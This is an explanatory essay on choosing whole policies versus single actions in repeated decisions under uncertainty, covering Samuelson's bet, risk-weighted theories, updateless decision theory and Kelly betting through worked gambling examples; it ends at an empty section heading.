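# Choosing policies or single actions in repeated decisions

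## What is the difference between choosing an action and choosing a policy?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The agent has options, beliefs about each option's results, and preferences among those results. A decision theory is a rule for choosing an option based on those beliefs and preferences.

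Many real decisions come in series. An investor moves money every month, and a gambler bets again after seeing how the last bet went. An agent in such a series can wait for each choice and pick the best action when the time comes. Or it can choose at the start a complete plan for every situation that might arise, which decision theorists call a policy. The two methods often lead to the same conduct, but not always, and the cases where they differ recur in both the theory of gambling and the theory of promises.

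### A bettor with two rounds

A bettor has 100 dollars and plays two rounds of a game, then stops. In each round, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and she can stake any part of her money on heads at even odds, so a 20-dollar stake wins or loses 20 dollars. Both bets favour her, since each dollar she stakes returns 1.20 dollars on average.

Her *action* in a round is the amount she stakes. Her *observation* is how the coin lands. A *history* is everything she has done and observed so far. It is empty before the first toss, and after one toss it might be "staked 20, saw heads". For every history she might reach, a *policy* specifies an action, or a probability for each action if she wants to choose partly at random. Here are four of the many policies open to her.

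| Policy | First stake | Stake after heads | Stake after tails | Final wealth (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 (1) |
| A fifth each time | 20 | 24 | 16 | 144 (0.36), 96 (0.48), 64 (0.16) |
| Chase losses | 20 | 0 | 40 | 120 (0.84), 40 (0.16) |
| All in | 100 | 200 | 0 | 400 (0.36), 0 (0.64) |

(Strictly, each policy also has entries for histories that its own first stake rules out, such as what the all-in bettor would do had she staked only 50. The table omits them.)

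The loss-chasing policy specifies an action for the round after a loss. If the first toss lands heads, the bettor never uses it, but she still has to count it when she ranks the policies beforehand because there is a 40% chance she will need it. Much of the later argument about policies is about whether such actions should still matter to an agent who has learned that she will not need them.

To compare policies she needs some measure of how good the results are. A *utility* is a number that expresses how much an agent values a result, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard formula for a lottery; for a policy π with possible final wealth w it becomes

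EU(π) = Σ P(w | π) · u(w).

If the bettor's utility equals the number of dollars she has, going all in has an expected utility of 0.36 × 400 + 0.64 × 0 = 144.

So far she has known the coin's bias. Suppose instead that the house drew the coin at random from a bag of two, one of which lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Her chance of heads on the first toss is still 0.6. If she sees heads, the probability that she has the better coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 2/3. If she sees tails, the probability that she has the better coin falls to 1/4, and the chance of heads on the second toss falls to 1/2, which makes the second bet fair. She is *updating* on evidence, which means replacing old probabilities with new ones that take into account what she has seen.

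A policy can have this learning built in, so choosing one in advance does not commit anyone to ignoring what happens. For example, "stake something after heads, sit out after tails" is an ordinary policy, and she can assess it before the first toss using only the probabilities of the four possible sequences (0.4 for two heads, 0.2 for each of the others).

### Three decision rules

Here h is the current history, a is an action and π is a policy. W_next is the bettor's wealth at the end of the current round, and W_end is her wealth when she goes home. E[… | …] means "the expected value of …, given …".

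- **Myopic action rule:** at h, choose the a that maximises E[u(W_next) | h, a]. The agent acts as if the present round were the only one.
- **Forward-looking action rule:** at h, choose the a that maximises E[u(W_end) | h, a, later choices]. The agent counts effects on all later rounds, given what it knows at h.
- **Policy rule:** at the start, choose the π that maximises E[u(W_end) | π]. Then at each h take the action π(h).

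The forward-looking rule requires predicting one's own later choices. The usual method is to work backwards, first finding the best second-round stake after each possible first round, then choosing the first-round stake given those later choices.

A small change to the game makes the myopic rule lead to a different choice from the other two. Suppose the house charges 5 dollars for a ticket to the second round, payable before the first toss. The bettor cares only about expected dollars, so she stakes all she has whenever she plays. If she follows the myopic action rule, she compares 120 dollars without the ticket (100 × 1.2) with 114 dollars with it (95 × 1.2), and doesn't buy it. If she follows the forward-looking action rule, she compares 120 dollars with 136.80 dollars (95 × 1.2 × 1.2), and buys it. She also buys it if she follows the policy rule.

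The label "action-level" fits both the myopic rule and the forward-looking rule, and many disputes depend on which one the speaker means. Critics who call choosing action by action short-sighted are right about the myopic rule but wrong about the forward-looking rule, whose user looks as far ahead as any planner.

At a given history, a forward-looking agent ignores every branch that its observations have ruled out, while an agent that follows the policy rule gives those branches their full original weight, because it ranked its policies *ex ante*, before any observation. In the bettor's game this makes no difference, because what she would have done after tails has no effect on the money she holds after heads. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the two methods often give equivalent results, and according to Arbital's online reference entry *Updateless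 decision theories*, they agree in all "normal problems". The standard exceptions involve someone who predicts what the agent would do.

### Three questions that any theory must answer

The formulas above assume expected utility, use the phrase "given a" without explaining what it means, and leave open why a later self should follow an earlier choice. These are separate issues, so a theory can combine its answers to them in many ways.

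**How should an agent score a distribution of results?** A *scoring rule* is any method of ranking the policies from the last column of the table, and different rules can put different policies first. If the bettor maximises expected dollars, going all in comes first with 144, ahead of betting a fifth (108.16), chasing losses (107.20) and sitting out (100). If extra money matters less to her the more she has, so that her utility is the square root of her wealth, betting a fifth has the highest expected utility at 10.30, followed by chasing losses (10.21), sitting out (10) and going all in (7.20). (A fifth is also the stake that Kelly betting prescribes for this coin.) If she considers only the worst possible result of each policy, sitting out comes first.

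An agent that evaluates policies therefore still needs a way to score them. Expected utility is the usual choice, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. But one can reject an axiom. Lara Buchak's theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds a function for how willing a person is to trade a chance of something good against a risk of something bad, and a bettor could score whole policies that way. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post from which the best-known policy-based theory grew, Dai (2009) used expected utility but called it a "temporary placeholder" until someone works out how to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

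Evidential and causal decision theory differ in what an agent should suppose when it considers a choice. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action using the probabilities the agent would have if it learned that it will perform the action, so it counts everything the action is a sign of, including things the action cannot affect. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would bring about, and holds fixed the probabilities of everything the action does not influence. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal value of an act A as U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does.

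Suppose the bettor's brother is gambling the family savings at another table, out of her sight, and the two of them tend to be reckless on the same evenings. If she stakes everything, that is evidence that he is being reckless with the savings, though her bet has no effect on them. On the evidential answer, this evidence is a reason not to stake everything, but on the causal answer it is not.

The same ambiguity arises when an agent evaluates a policy, since "suppose I follow π" can also be read either way. Soares and Fallenstein therefore treat choosing policies and deciding what to suppose as separate issues. They argue that maximising expected utility does not determine the best action without a method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently, and they show that an agent can choose whole policies and still suppose the wrong things when evaluating them.

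**How should earlier and later choices relate?** The encyclopedia uses the example of Ulysses. He would most like to sail past the sirens unbound, hear them and go home, but once he hears them he will want to stay. A *naive* chooser sets out on the plan he now likes best without checking whether he will stick to it, and ends up on the island. (The encyclopedia also calls him "myopic", but unlike the myopic action rule, he looks far ahead; his mistake is about what he will later choose.) A *sophisticated* chooser predicts his later choices and takes them as given when he plans, so he has the crew tie him to the mast.

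*Resolute choice* means carrying out an earlier plan even when re-evaluating the options would lead the agent to choose differently. *Updateless choice* means following the policy that is best as judged from before the agent's observations. The two often produce the same behaviour, but an updateless agent need not have made a plan. Partway through a problem, it can work out which policy would have been best from the start and follow it.

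### How policy-based theories developed

Early decision theorists thought that a sequence of decisions reduces to a single choice among contingency plans, or strategies, but this view "now has few adherents", according to the *Decision Theory* entry on Encyclopedia.com. The view is appealing because once the bettor fixes a policy, every sequence of tosses leads to a definite final sum, so the policy behaves like one big bet. However, a table of strategies leaves out that the agent can choose again in the second round.

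Philosophers returned to plans in the 1980s through the problem of cooperation. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to be disposed to keep to a fair cooperative scheme even where breaking it would pay. Edward McClennen argued in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that the benefit arises *ex ante*, before the choice is made. People known to cooperate get into profitable arrangements that exclude known opportunists, so they gain from the opportunities to choose and not from the choices themselves. McClennen had been developing his theory of resolute choice since a 1985 paper, and published a book on it, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, in 1990. On his account, a resolute agent does not act against its own wishes, because its preferences among actions at the moment of choice already reflect the plan.

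Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, makes the case with a story adapted from Hume. My crops ripen next week and yours a fortnight from now, and each of us does better if we harvest together. Once you have helped me, helping you takes work and gains me nothing. I am about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so I have no reputation to protect. If I choose each action by its future consequences, I will not help you. You can foresee this, so you do not help me either, and we both harvest alone. Gauthier's remedy is to base reasons for acting on whole courses of action. I cannot choose a course in which I sincerely assure you that I will help and then break my word. Of the courses I can choose, the best is to give the assurance and keep it, which gives me a reason to help with your harvest. The argument depends on your being a good judge of sincerity, so that you respond to my plan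 before I carry it out. Gauthier also admits that the remedy has limits, because people deliberate from changing points in time and no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them always makes a life go best.

A second line of work began on LessWrong, an online forum, with a post that Wei Dai published on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai pictured the agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The agent skips the conventional first step of using the input to revise its probabilities. Instead, for each possible output, it estimates how all the worlds it cares about would run if the program gave that output on that input, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. In ordinary cases this reproduces Bayesian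 reasoning. For example, an agent asked to forecast draws from an urn of five red and five white balls should arrive at the share of red balls still in the urn.

This first version still selected one output for one input, and Dai soon changed it. Suppose one copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another receives 2, each must name A or B, and both win 10 dollars if the letters differ. A copy that considers only its own output has no more reason to say A than B, and since the copies reason alike, they may well say the same letter. If each copy instead ranks whole mappings from inputs to outputs, both can choose "A on 1, B on 2". In the revised procedure, as McAllister (2011) describes it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E) for every input-output mapping f, where M(f, E) is the weight it gives to the course of events E if it implements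 f. It then selects the best mapping, f*, and returns f*(X) for input X. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* now defines the theory similarly, as choosing the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by the agent's prior beliefs. That page credits Dai with inventing the theory, while Arbital names Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor.

Soares and Fallenstein, who studied ideal artificial agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the term "policy selection" for any theory that ranks policies instead of actions, and they list Gauthier among its forerunners. Their policies map observations to actions, which differs only slightly from mapping histories to actions, because if a policy involves no randomness, an agent can reconstruct its past actions from the policy and its observations. They also claim that agents that select policies do better whenever the two methods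 disagree, since such an agent can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not vice versa. This is hard to dispute as a claim about average results calculated before any observations are made, provided the agent can correctly work out what each policy would lead to. An agent that has already made its observation may still ask why its next action should depend on an average over things it now knows did not happen.

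## When do the two ways of choosing agree?

In most problems, the branches a bettor has left behind add the same amount to the value of every option still open to her, so counting them doesn't change which option is best.

The two ways of choosing agree if the agent maximises expected utility, updates by conditional probability, wants the same things throughout, remembers everything, controls her later actions, and faces an environment that responds only to actions. The proof below also assumes a known last round and a finite number of possible actions and observations.

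### Splitting the value of a policy

A complete history z records everything up to the end of the problem, and u(z) is its utility. In each round the agent acts and then observes something, with a probability P(o | h, a) that depends on the history so far and on the action. Multiplying these probabilities along the way gives the probability of a complete history under a policy π. (If the policy chooses partly at random, the probabilities of the actions go into the product too.) The earlier formula for a policy's expected utility then becomes

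EU(π) = Σ P(z | π) · u(z), summed over all z.

Now consider the start of some round. Every complete history passes through exactly one history h at that moment, so the terms fall into groups, one for each h:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · V(π, h), summed over all h.

Here V(π, h) is the expected utility of following π from h onwards, given that h has happened. The weight P(h | π) depends only on what the policy prescribes before h, and V(π, h) depends only on what it prescribes at h and afterwards. So if the agent changes her policy from h onwards, only V(π, h) changes in the sum.

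Suppose π is the best policy ex ante and reaches h with positive probability. If another way of continuing from h had a higher V, switching to it at h would raise EU by P(h | π) times the improvement. Since π is already best, no such continuation exists. So a forward-looking agent has no reason to depart from π at any history that π reaches with positive probability.

The other half of the proof works backwards from the last round. At each last-round history, the forward-looking agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, so no policy has a higher V there. One round earlier, the value of an action is the average of the maximum values at the histories that can follow it, weighted by P(o | h, a). No policy can do better at those later histories, and she takes the action with the highest average, so no policy can do better at this history either. Repeating this step leads back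 to the empty history, where V is EU, so her choices make up a best policy.

The two rules can still choose differently between tied options, with no loss in value. They can also differ at histories that the chosen policy never reaches, because the weight P(h | π) is zero there and any action satisfies the policy rule.

The bettor from the first section shows the split in numbers. She has 100 dollars, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and the house has drawn her coin from the bag of two. Let s be her first stake, x her stake after heads and y her stake after tails. Then

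EU = 0.6 · [⅔ √(100 + s + x) + ⅓ √(100 + s − x)] + 0.4 · [½ √(100 − s + y) + ½ √(100 − s − y)].

The stake x appears only in the first bracket, and the factor 0.6 scales every choice of x equally, so it doesn't change which x is best. Under both rules, she therefore stakes 60 per cent of her money after heads and nothing after tails. Given those later choices, her best first stake is 42.86 dollars, for an expected utility of 10.58. A myopic bettor would stake only 38.46 dollars, because she ignores the better second bet that would follow heads.

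### What each condition contributes

| Condition | What it supports in the proof | A bettor who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of a policy is a sum with a separate term for each history | Her score for one branch depends on what happens in the others |
| Conditional probability | The probabilities inside V are the ones she will use at h | After one head she thinks she is on a streak, puts the chance of another at 0.9, and stakes 98 per cent of her money |
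| Stable utilities | The same u appears at the start and at h | Winning changes her: after heads she cares only about expected dollars and stakes everything |
| Full memory | She can choose x and y separately | She forgets how the first toss fell, so one stake must serve in both brackets |
| Control over later actions | She can carry out the best continuation | She knows that she will chase her losses after tails, whatever she plans |
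| Environment that responds only to actions | The weights depend on earlier actions alone, and each V on later actions alone | The house predicts what she would do after tails and adjusts the odds after heads |

Lack of control is the easiest problem to fix. If the bettor is certain to chase her losses, she can remove from her list every policy whose y is anything other than chasing them, and the two rules then agree again about s and x. Forgetfulness and prediction cause more serious disagreements, which a later section discusses.

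Expected utility is the condition that decision theorists dispute most. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a theorem that Peter Hammond proved in 1988, which runs in the opposite direction from the proof above. If an agent always carries out its plans, and at each point chooses only by what is still possible, then its preferences satisfy independence, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Independence requires that an agent who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a chance t of A to the same chance of B, when both give C otherwise. An agent whose scoring rule breaks independence must therefore, in some problem, either abandon a plan or let outcomes that are no longer possible influence its choice. The essay defends the second option, called resolute choice.

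### Samuelson's bet

*Risk and Uncertainty* (Samuelson, 1963) describes the best-known test of these ideas. Over lunch, Samuelson offered some colleagues a bet with an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100. One of them refused, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he offered to take a hundred such bets.

One bet has a mean gain of 50 dollars and a 50 per cent chance of a loss. A hundred bets have a mean gain of 5,000 dollars, and the bettor loses money overall only if he wins 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.0004. The worst case is a loss of 10,000 dollars, with a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰.

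Samuelson thought that this was a mistake for anyone who maximises expected utility, and he proved a theorem to show it. Suppose the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth w that he could reach during the series:

½ · u(w + 200) + ½ · u(w − 100) < u(w).

Whatever he has by the hundredth bet, skipping that bet is better than taking it, so a series of 99 bets is better than a series of 100. By the same reasoning, 98 bets are better than 99, and so on down to none. This is backward induction again, and it also rules out more flexible plans, such as betting only while ahead, because removing the last bet improves any policy that includes one.

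The colleague's stated reason was that he was virtually certain to come out ahead. Samuelson considers someone who makes this a rule and always chooses the option more likely to leave him better off. That person's preferences can be circular. Let X be a 51 per cent chance of a small gain and a 49 per cent chance of a large loss, and let Z be a 51 per cent chance of a small loss and a 49 per cent chance of a large gain. He would choose X over doing nothing, and doing nothing over Z. But if X and Z are independent, he would also choose Z over X, because Z turns out better unless the small gain and the small loss occur together, which happens about 26 per cent of the time.

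### How much the theorem assumes

Refusing the bet today is common and looks sensible, but refusing it at every level of wealth is a much stronger commitment. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts a single bet when (w + 200)(w − 100) is greater than w², which is true whenever her wealth w is above 200 dollars. If she has 5,000 dollars, she accepts one bet but refuses a binding contract for a hundred, because a long run of losses would bankrupt her. These preferences are the reverse of those of Samuelson's colleague, who also could not opt out midway. If the agent may stop when she likes, she does better by betting while her wealth stays above 200 dollars than by never betting.

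An agent who refuses the bet at every level of wealth has extreme preferences about larger bets. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) cites a result by Matthew Rabin that such an agent must also turn down an even chance of losing 200 dollars or winning 20,000. If each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before, she must refuse to risk 200 dollars on an even chance of any prize, however large. Let m be the average utility of each of the last 100 dollars she owns. Since she refuses the bet now, the next 200 dollars are worth less than m/2 each on average. Since she would refuse it again with 200 dollars more, the 200 after that are worth less than m/4 each, and so on. Any prize therefore adds less than 200 · (m/2 + m/4 + …) = 200m to her utility, while losing 200 dollars lowers it by at least 200m.

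Some utility functions meet the premise, such as u(w) = −e^(−aw) with a above about 0.0048, for which willingness to bet doesn't depend on wealth. But an expected-utility agent can easily behave just as the colleague did. Suppose each dollar above today's wealth is worth 1 and each dollar below it is worth 2.5. One bet has an expected utility of ½ · 200 − ½ · 250 = −25, so he refuses it. A hundred bets have an expected utility of just under 5,000, because he so rarely ends up below today's wealth, so he accepts them. Ross (1999) argues in *Adding Risks* that accepting a series of good bets that one would refuse singly is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". Samuelson warned in his last footnote against applying the theorem this broadly. He wrote that a long series may well be worth taking if single bets become acceptable at higher incomes.

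The policy rule and the forward-looking rule also agree for this colleague. If he faces the hundred bets one at a time and looks ahead, he takes the first, because winning it raises his wealth to a level where later bets are good ones. He refuses only under the myopic rule, and then he refuses all hundred because his wealth never changes.

### A score that separates plans from actions

Cases where the two rules disagree are easier to find if the bettor doesn't maximize expected utility. Suppose a bettor scores each distribution of gains by its mean minus half its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A single Samuelson bet has a mean of 50 dollars and a standard deviation of 150 dollars. For the total gain from n independent bets, the mean grows in proportion to n but the standard deviation grows with the square root of n, so the score is 50n − 75√n.

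| Number of bets | Mean | Half the standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | 106 | −6 |
| 3 | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 750 | 4,250 |

This bettor is now offered three bets in a row and sees each result. The plan to take all three scores 20, so she bets under the policy rule. But when she reaches the third bet, her earlier winnings and losses are settled. They shift the mean but no longer add any spread, so the last bet scores −25 by itself and she refuses it if she evaluates it afresh. If she foresees this, the second bet is effectively the last, so she refuses that too, and then the first, which means she takes none of the bets under the forward-looking rule.

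The first step of the proof fails here because the standard deviation of the total is not a sum with one term for each history. How much a bet adds to it depends on which other results are still uncertain. The hundredth bet raises the mean by 50 dollars. It raises half the standard deviation by less than 4 dollars if the other 99 bets are unsettled, but by 75 dollars if they are settled.

If a friend played for her and reported only the final total, she would not know the results of the first two bets when she chose the third, and she would take all three under either rule. The rules disagree because she learns results along the way. Thoma holds that the timing of the results makes no difference, but only because the sophisticated chooser in her example treats the remaining bets as a new problem and ignores the earlier ones.

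### Does a long series remove aversion to risk?

The table suggests a way to defend expected utility without the independence axiom. People face thousands of risky choices in a lifetime. If they judge these choices together, perhaps any reasonable scoring rule leads to nearly the same decisions as maximising the mean.

Armstrong (2009) proves a version of this idea in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. He takes a utility function as given and measures means and standard deviations in its units. He replaces independence with two assumptions. The first is that the agent never prefers a lottery with a positive mean to receiving that mean for certain. The second is that a lottery is worth nearly its mean if its standard deviation is small enough relative to that mean: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the agent prefers any lottery with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation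 below δμ to a sure (1 − ε)μ.

If the agent takes all of n independent lotteries, each with mean β > 0 and standard deviation below K, the total has mean nβ and standard deviation below K√n. Once √n is greater than K/(βδ), the spread is narrow enough for the second assumption to apply, so the agent prefers the whole series to a sure (1 − ε)nβ. If the agent refused more than a share ε of the lotteries, the mean would be lower than that sure amount, and by the first assumption the value would be too. The agent must therefore accept more than a share 1 − ε of the lotteries, which Armstrong describes as expected utility entering through aggregation.

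The theorem guarantees that the bettor who subtracts half the standard deviation accepts more than 90 per cent of Samuelson's bets once there are at least about 225 of them. This is only a sufficient number, and she actually accepts far shorter series.

Armstrong's result assumes the policy rule, because it is about an agent who evaluates the series as a whole. It allows her to refuse any particular lottery, as long as she doesn't refuse too many. If the same bettor instead uses the forward-looking rule and knows which bet is the last, she refuses every bet, however many there are.

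Independence between the lotteries also matters a great deal. If a single toss decided all hundred of Samuelson's bets, the standard deviation would be 15,000 dollars and the score would be 5,000 − 7,500 = −2,500. Investments that fall together in a crash are closer to this case than to separate coin tosses.

Armstrong's theorem doesn't contradict Samuelson's either. An agent with the utility function −e^(−0.005w) refuses a package of a million of the bets, although the standard deviation of their total is only 0.3 per cent of its mean. Armstrong's theorem doesn't apply to this case. If outcomes are measured in dollars, her preferences violate its assumption about narrow lotteries, and if they are measured in her own utility, each bet has a negative mean.

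Thoma uses a similar argument against a particular rival of expected utility, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. Buchak's agent starts from the worst result and adds each step up to a better one, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + Σ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) · r(P(at least uⱼ)), summed from j = 2.

With r(p) = p², the score is the average of the worse of two independent plays. For Samuelson's bet, the worse of two plays is a gain of 200 with probability ¼ and a loss of 100 with probability ¾, so the score is −25. Three bets taken together already have a positive score, and a hundred score about 4,155. (Thoma gives 4,004.56, but the difference does not affect her argument.) Buchak's theory therefore appears to vindicate the colleague, even if his utility equals the number of dollars he has.

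Thoma replies that hardly anyone faces just one small gamble. A commuter chooses every day between cycling, which always takes the same time, and a train that may be early or late. If the stakes match those of Samuelson's bet and the commuter uses r(p) = p², she cycles when she considers her journeys two at a time but takes the train when she considers them three at a time. To settle how she should group them, Thoma draws on Joyce's principle that a decision about a small part of one's life is rational only if one has reason to expect the same answer from the full problem. The full problem contains a very long series of gambles, and as the number of independent repetitions grows, the risk-weighted value per gamble approaches the ordinary mean. So an agent who plans over her whole life and sticks to the plan treats small gambles almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, and no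 longer shows the caution about them that the theory was meant to explain.

A defender of Buchak could drop the requirement to stick to the plan. The colleague would then refuse each bet in turn, even though at the start he would pay thousands of dollars to bind himself to accept them all. Or the defender could let people frame their choices as they like. Thoma answers that the theory would then permit nearly any pattern of accepting and refusing, and give little guidance.

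She also suggests that even an agent who does not stick to plans may accept the bets if the series has no known end, because backward induction then has no last round to start from. This removes the argument for refusing, but it doesn't show that the agent will accept. If the agent expects to refuse every later bet, accepting now means taking a single bet, which scores −25.

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that over a long series of choices many agents will favour the option with the higher mean, but thinks that enough exceptions remain for risk aversion to matter. When two options have equal means, such as a sure gain of 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing, a risk-averse agent prefers the sure gain however many times she faces the choice. Even when the means differ, she may prefer the higher mean only if she faces the choice more times than a lifetime allows.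 He imagines a donor who can pay to cure one person of blindness, or pay for a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. If her utility is the square root of the number cured, she prefers the gamble only when she faces the choice more than 2,540 times. If it is ln(v + 1), where v is the number cured, she must face the choice about 5,060 times.

Wilkinson gives the figure for Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² as only 11 repetitions, which cannot be right. Eleven such gambles have a 90 per cent chance of curing nobody, and they score about 1.1, while the sure cures score 11. The correct number is roughly 320,000, which makes his objection much stronger than he claims.

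Agreement also depends on the stakes, because however many small gambles come later, a risk-averse theory will still recommend caution if the present decision is large enough. One of Wilkinson's examples is Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons. He argues that a theory which differs from the mean only in such cases still differs in the most important decisions. Thoma's conclusion is about small stakes, so it is compatible with Wilkinson's on this point. Wilkinson and Thoma disagree about whether agreement on small gambles is enough to make Buchak's theory redundant.

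Wilkinson also offers a theorem about expected-utility agents. He claims that if an agent's aversion to a given dollar risk always rises or always falls with wealth, enough repetitions will make her prefer whichever option has the higher mean. As stated, the theorem is too broad. An agent with utility u(w) = −e^(−0.005w) − e^(−0.01w) becomes steadily less averse to risk as her wealth grows, but she still refuses Samuelson's bet at every wealth. By Samuelson's theorem, she must then refuse every series of such bets, although each has a positive mean. Her choice about a series depends on whether she would accept the single bet at some wealth she might reach.

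Risk can also keep its full weight in an arbitrarily long series if the agent's utility depends on the path and not just the final sum. Chen, Epstein and Zhang, in *Approximate Optimality and the Risk/Reward Tradeoff Given Repeated Gambles*, study a gambler who chooses one of several slot machines in each round, knows the odds of each, and picks a full policy in advance. They ask whether she should stay with one machine when she has many rounds ahead, and leave Samuelson's fallacy aside. They assume her utility depends on the average payoff and on a measure of how far the payoffs strayed from what she expected at each step, and they scale that measure so that it doesn't fade as the rounds accumulate.

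In one version, she subtracts α times the squared total deviation. Playing a machine with mean μ and variance σ² throughout is then worth μ − ασ² per round, for any number of rounds. With α = 1/300, Samuelson's bet is worth −25 per round whether she plays once or a hundred times. A gambler like this should stay with one machine, because she makes the same trade-off between risk and reward whatever has happened so far.

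In another version, the gambler's utility function penalizes only totals below expectation. Her tolerance for risk then depends on how she has done so far, and for some machines and parameters the best policy switches between machines. In both versions she maximizes expected utility over complete histories, so the agreement theorem applies. When she switches machines, she is still following her plan, which already specified when to switch.

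### What people do with repeated gambles

Experiments have mostly found that people come closer to maximising the mean when they will play a gamble many times. Wulff, Hills and Hertwig (2012) review this work in *Adaptive Information Search and Decision Making over Single and Repeated Plays*. They report that Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky found that physicians decide differently about individual cases than about groups of cases, and that Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found a similar difference in investment decisions. Benartzi and Thaler attribute people's caution about gambles to what they call myopic loss aversion, in which people dislike losses more than they like equal gains and judge each gamble separately.

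For their own experiment, Wulff and colleagues recruited 124 people, most of them students in Basel. Each made twelve choices between a fairly safe gamble and a risky one whose mean payoff was 1.5 to 1.8 times as high. In one problem, the options were 3 points for certain and a 5 per cent chance of 92 points. Before choosing, participants drew as many free samples from each option as they wanted, without being told the odds.

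One group knew that their bonus would be the sum of a hundred draws from one of the options they chose. A second group would get a single draw multiplied by a hundred, which has the same mean but ten times the standard deviation. The repeated-play group chose the risky option significantly more often (p < 0.001) and took more samples before choosing (p = 0.029). The researchers analysed only 82 of the 124 people because they excluded those who chose erratically on control problems or failed to sample both options, so the result may not extend to less careful choosers.

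Any expected-utility agent who dislikes risk would also rather have the sum of a hundred draws than one draw multiplied by a hundred, so this preference does not show that people commit Samuelson's fallacy. Samuelson himself thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of 1 dollar against 2 instead of one bet of 100 dollars against 200. This keeps the mean at 50 dollars and cuts the standard deviation from 150 to 15. He argued that the small bets divide a single risk, whereas taking a hundred full-sized bets adds more risks.

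A third group in the experiment bears more directly on Thoma's argument. Its members received the sum of one draw from each option they chose, so they too had a series of gambles to consider as a whole. They chose much like the single-play group, taking the option with the higher mean less often than the repeated-play group did. People apparently combine gambles when someone presents them as repetitions of one choice, but not when the gambles merely follow one another. If Thoma is right about how to frame a decision, many people in this group framed theirs too narrowly.

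## Does choosing a whole policy lead to Kelly betting?

Suppose the bettor from the first section keeps playing at even odds with the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. If she stakes everything each time, her wealth grows by 20 per cent per round on average, but the first tail ruins her. If she follows Kelly betting and stakes a fifth each time, she never goes broke and her money tends to grow. A bettor who wants to maximise her expected wealth would still go all in if she compared whole policies instead of judging each action alone. However, a commenter on *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, an online post about this coin, took Kelly betting as evidence that an optimal policy need not consist of optimal actions.

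But a bettor who ranks whole policies by expected dollars also stakes everything in every round. A bettor with logarithmic utility stakes a fifth of her money, even if she looks only one round ahead. The difference comes from their utility functions.

### The Kelly stake

Let the bettor stake the same share f of her wealth in every round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f, so after n rounds with H heads she has

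W_n = W₀ · (1 + f)^H · (1 − f)^(n−H).

Her growth rate, the average change in the logarithm of her wealth per round, is therefore

(1/n) · ln(W_n / W₀) = (H/n) · ln(1 + f) + (1 − H/n) · ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, H/n approaches 0.6 with probability one, so the growth rate approaches

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of g is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero when 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), or f = 0.2. At that stake the growth rate is 0.0201, so over a long run her money grows by about 2 per cent per round and doubles about every 34 rounds. If she stakes more than about 39 per cent, g is negative and her wealth shrinks towards zero, even though every bet is in her favour.

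Kelly (1956) derived this stake in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* while working on communication theory at Bell Labs. He imagined a gambler with a noisy private wire that brings him the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams while he can still bet at even odds. If each message has a 0.6 probability of being correct, he should bet a fifth of his money on the reported winner. His money's growth rate, using base-two logarithms, is then 0.029 per game. This equals the rate, in bits per game, at which the wire transmits information by Claude Shannon's definition.

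For a bet that pays b dollars of profit per dollar staked and wins with probability p, the same derivation gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b,

and the bettor stakes nothing if this is negative. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* gives the example of a fair coin that pays two to one, for which the stake is a quarter. The formula is equivalent to dividing the average profit per dollar by the odds, so long shots get small stakes. In a table by Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, every bet earns 14 cents per dollar on average, but the Kelly stake is 14 per cent of wealth at even odds and only 2.8 per cent at five to one.

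When there are several possible outcomes, Kelly's method can include bets that lose money on average. Suppose three horses, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have winning chances of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, and a winning dollar returns 4 dollars on Ash, 2 on Birch and 3 on Cedar. A dollar on Birch returns 80 cents on average, so a bettor who maximises expected dollars would never bet on it. Kelly's method puts 40 per cent of the bettor's wealth on Ash and 20 per cent on Birch, and leaves 40 per cent unbet. The bet on Birch is insurance against Ash losing, and it raises her growth rate from 0.144 to 0.166.

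### Ten rounds with different stakes

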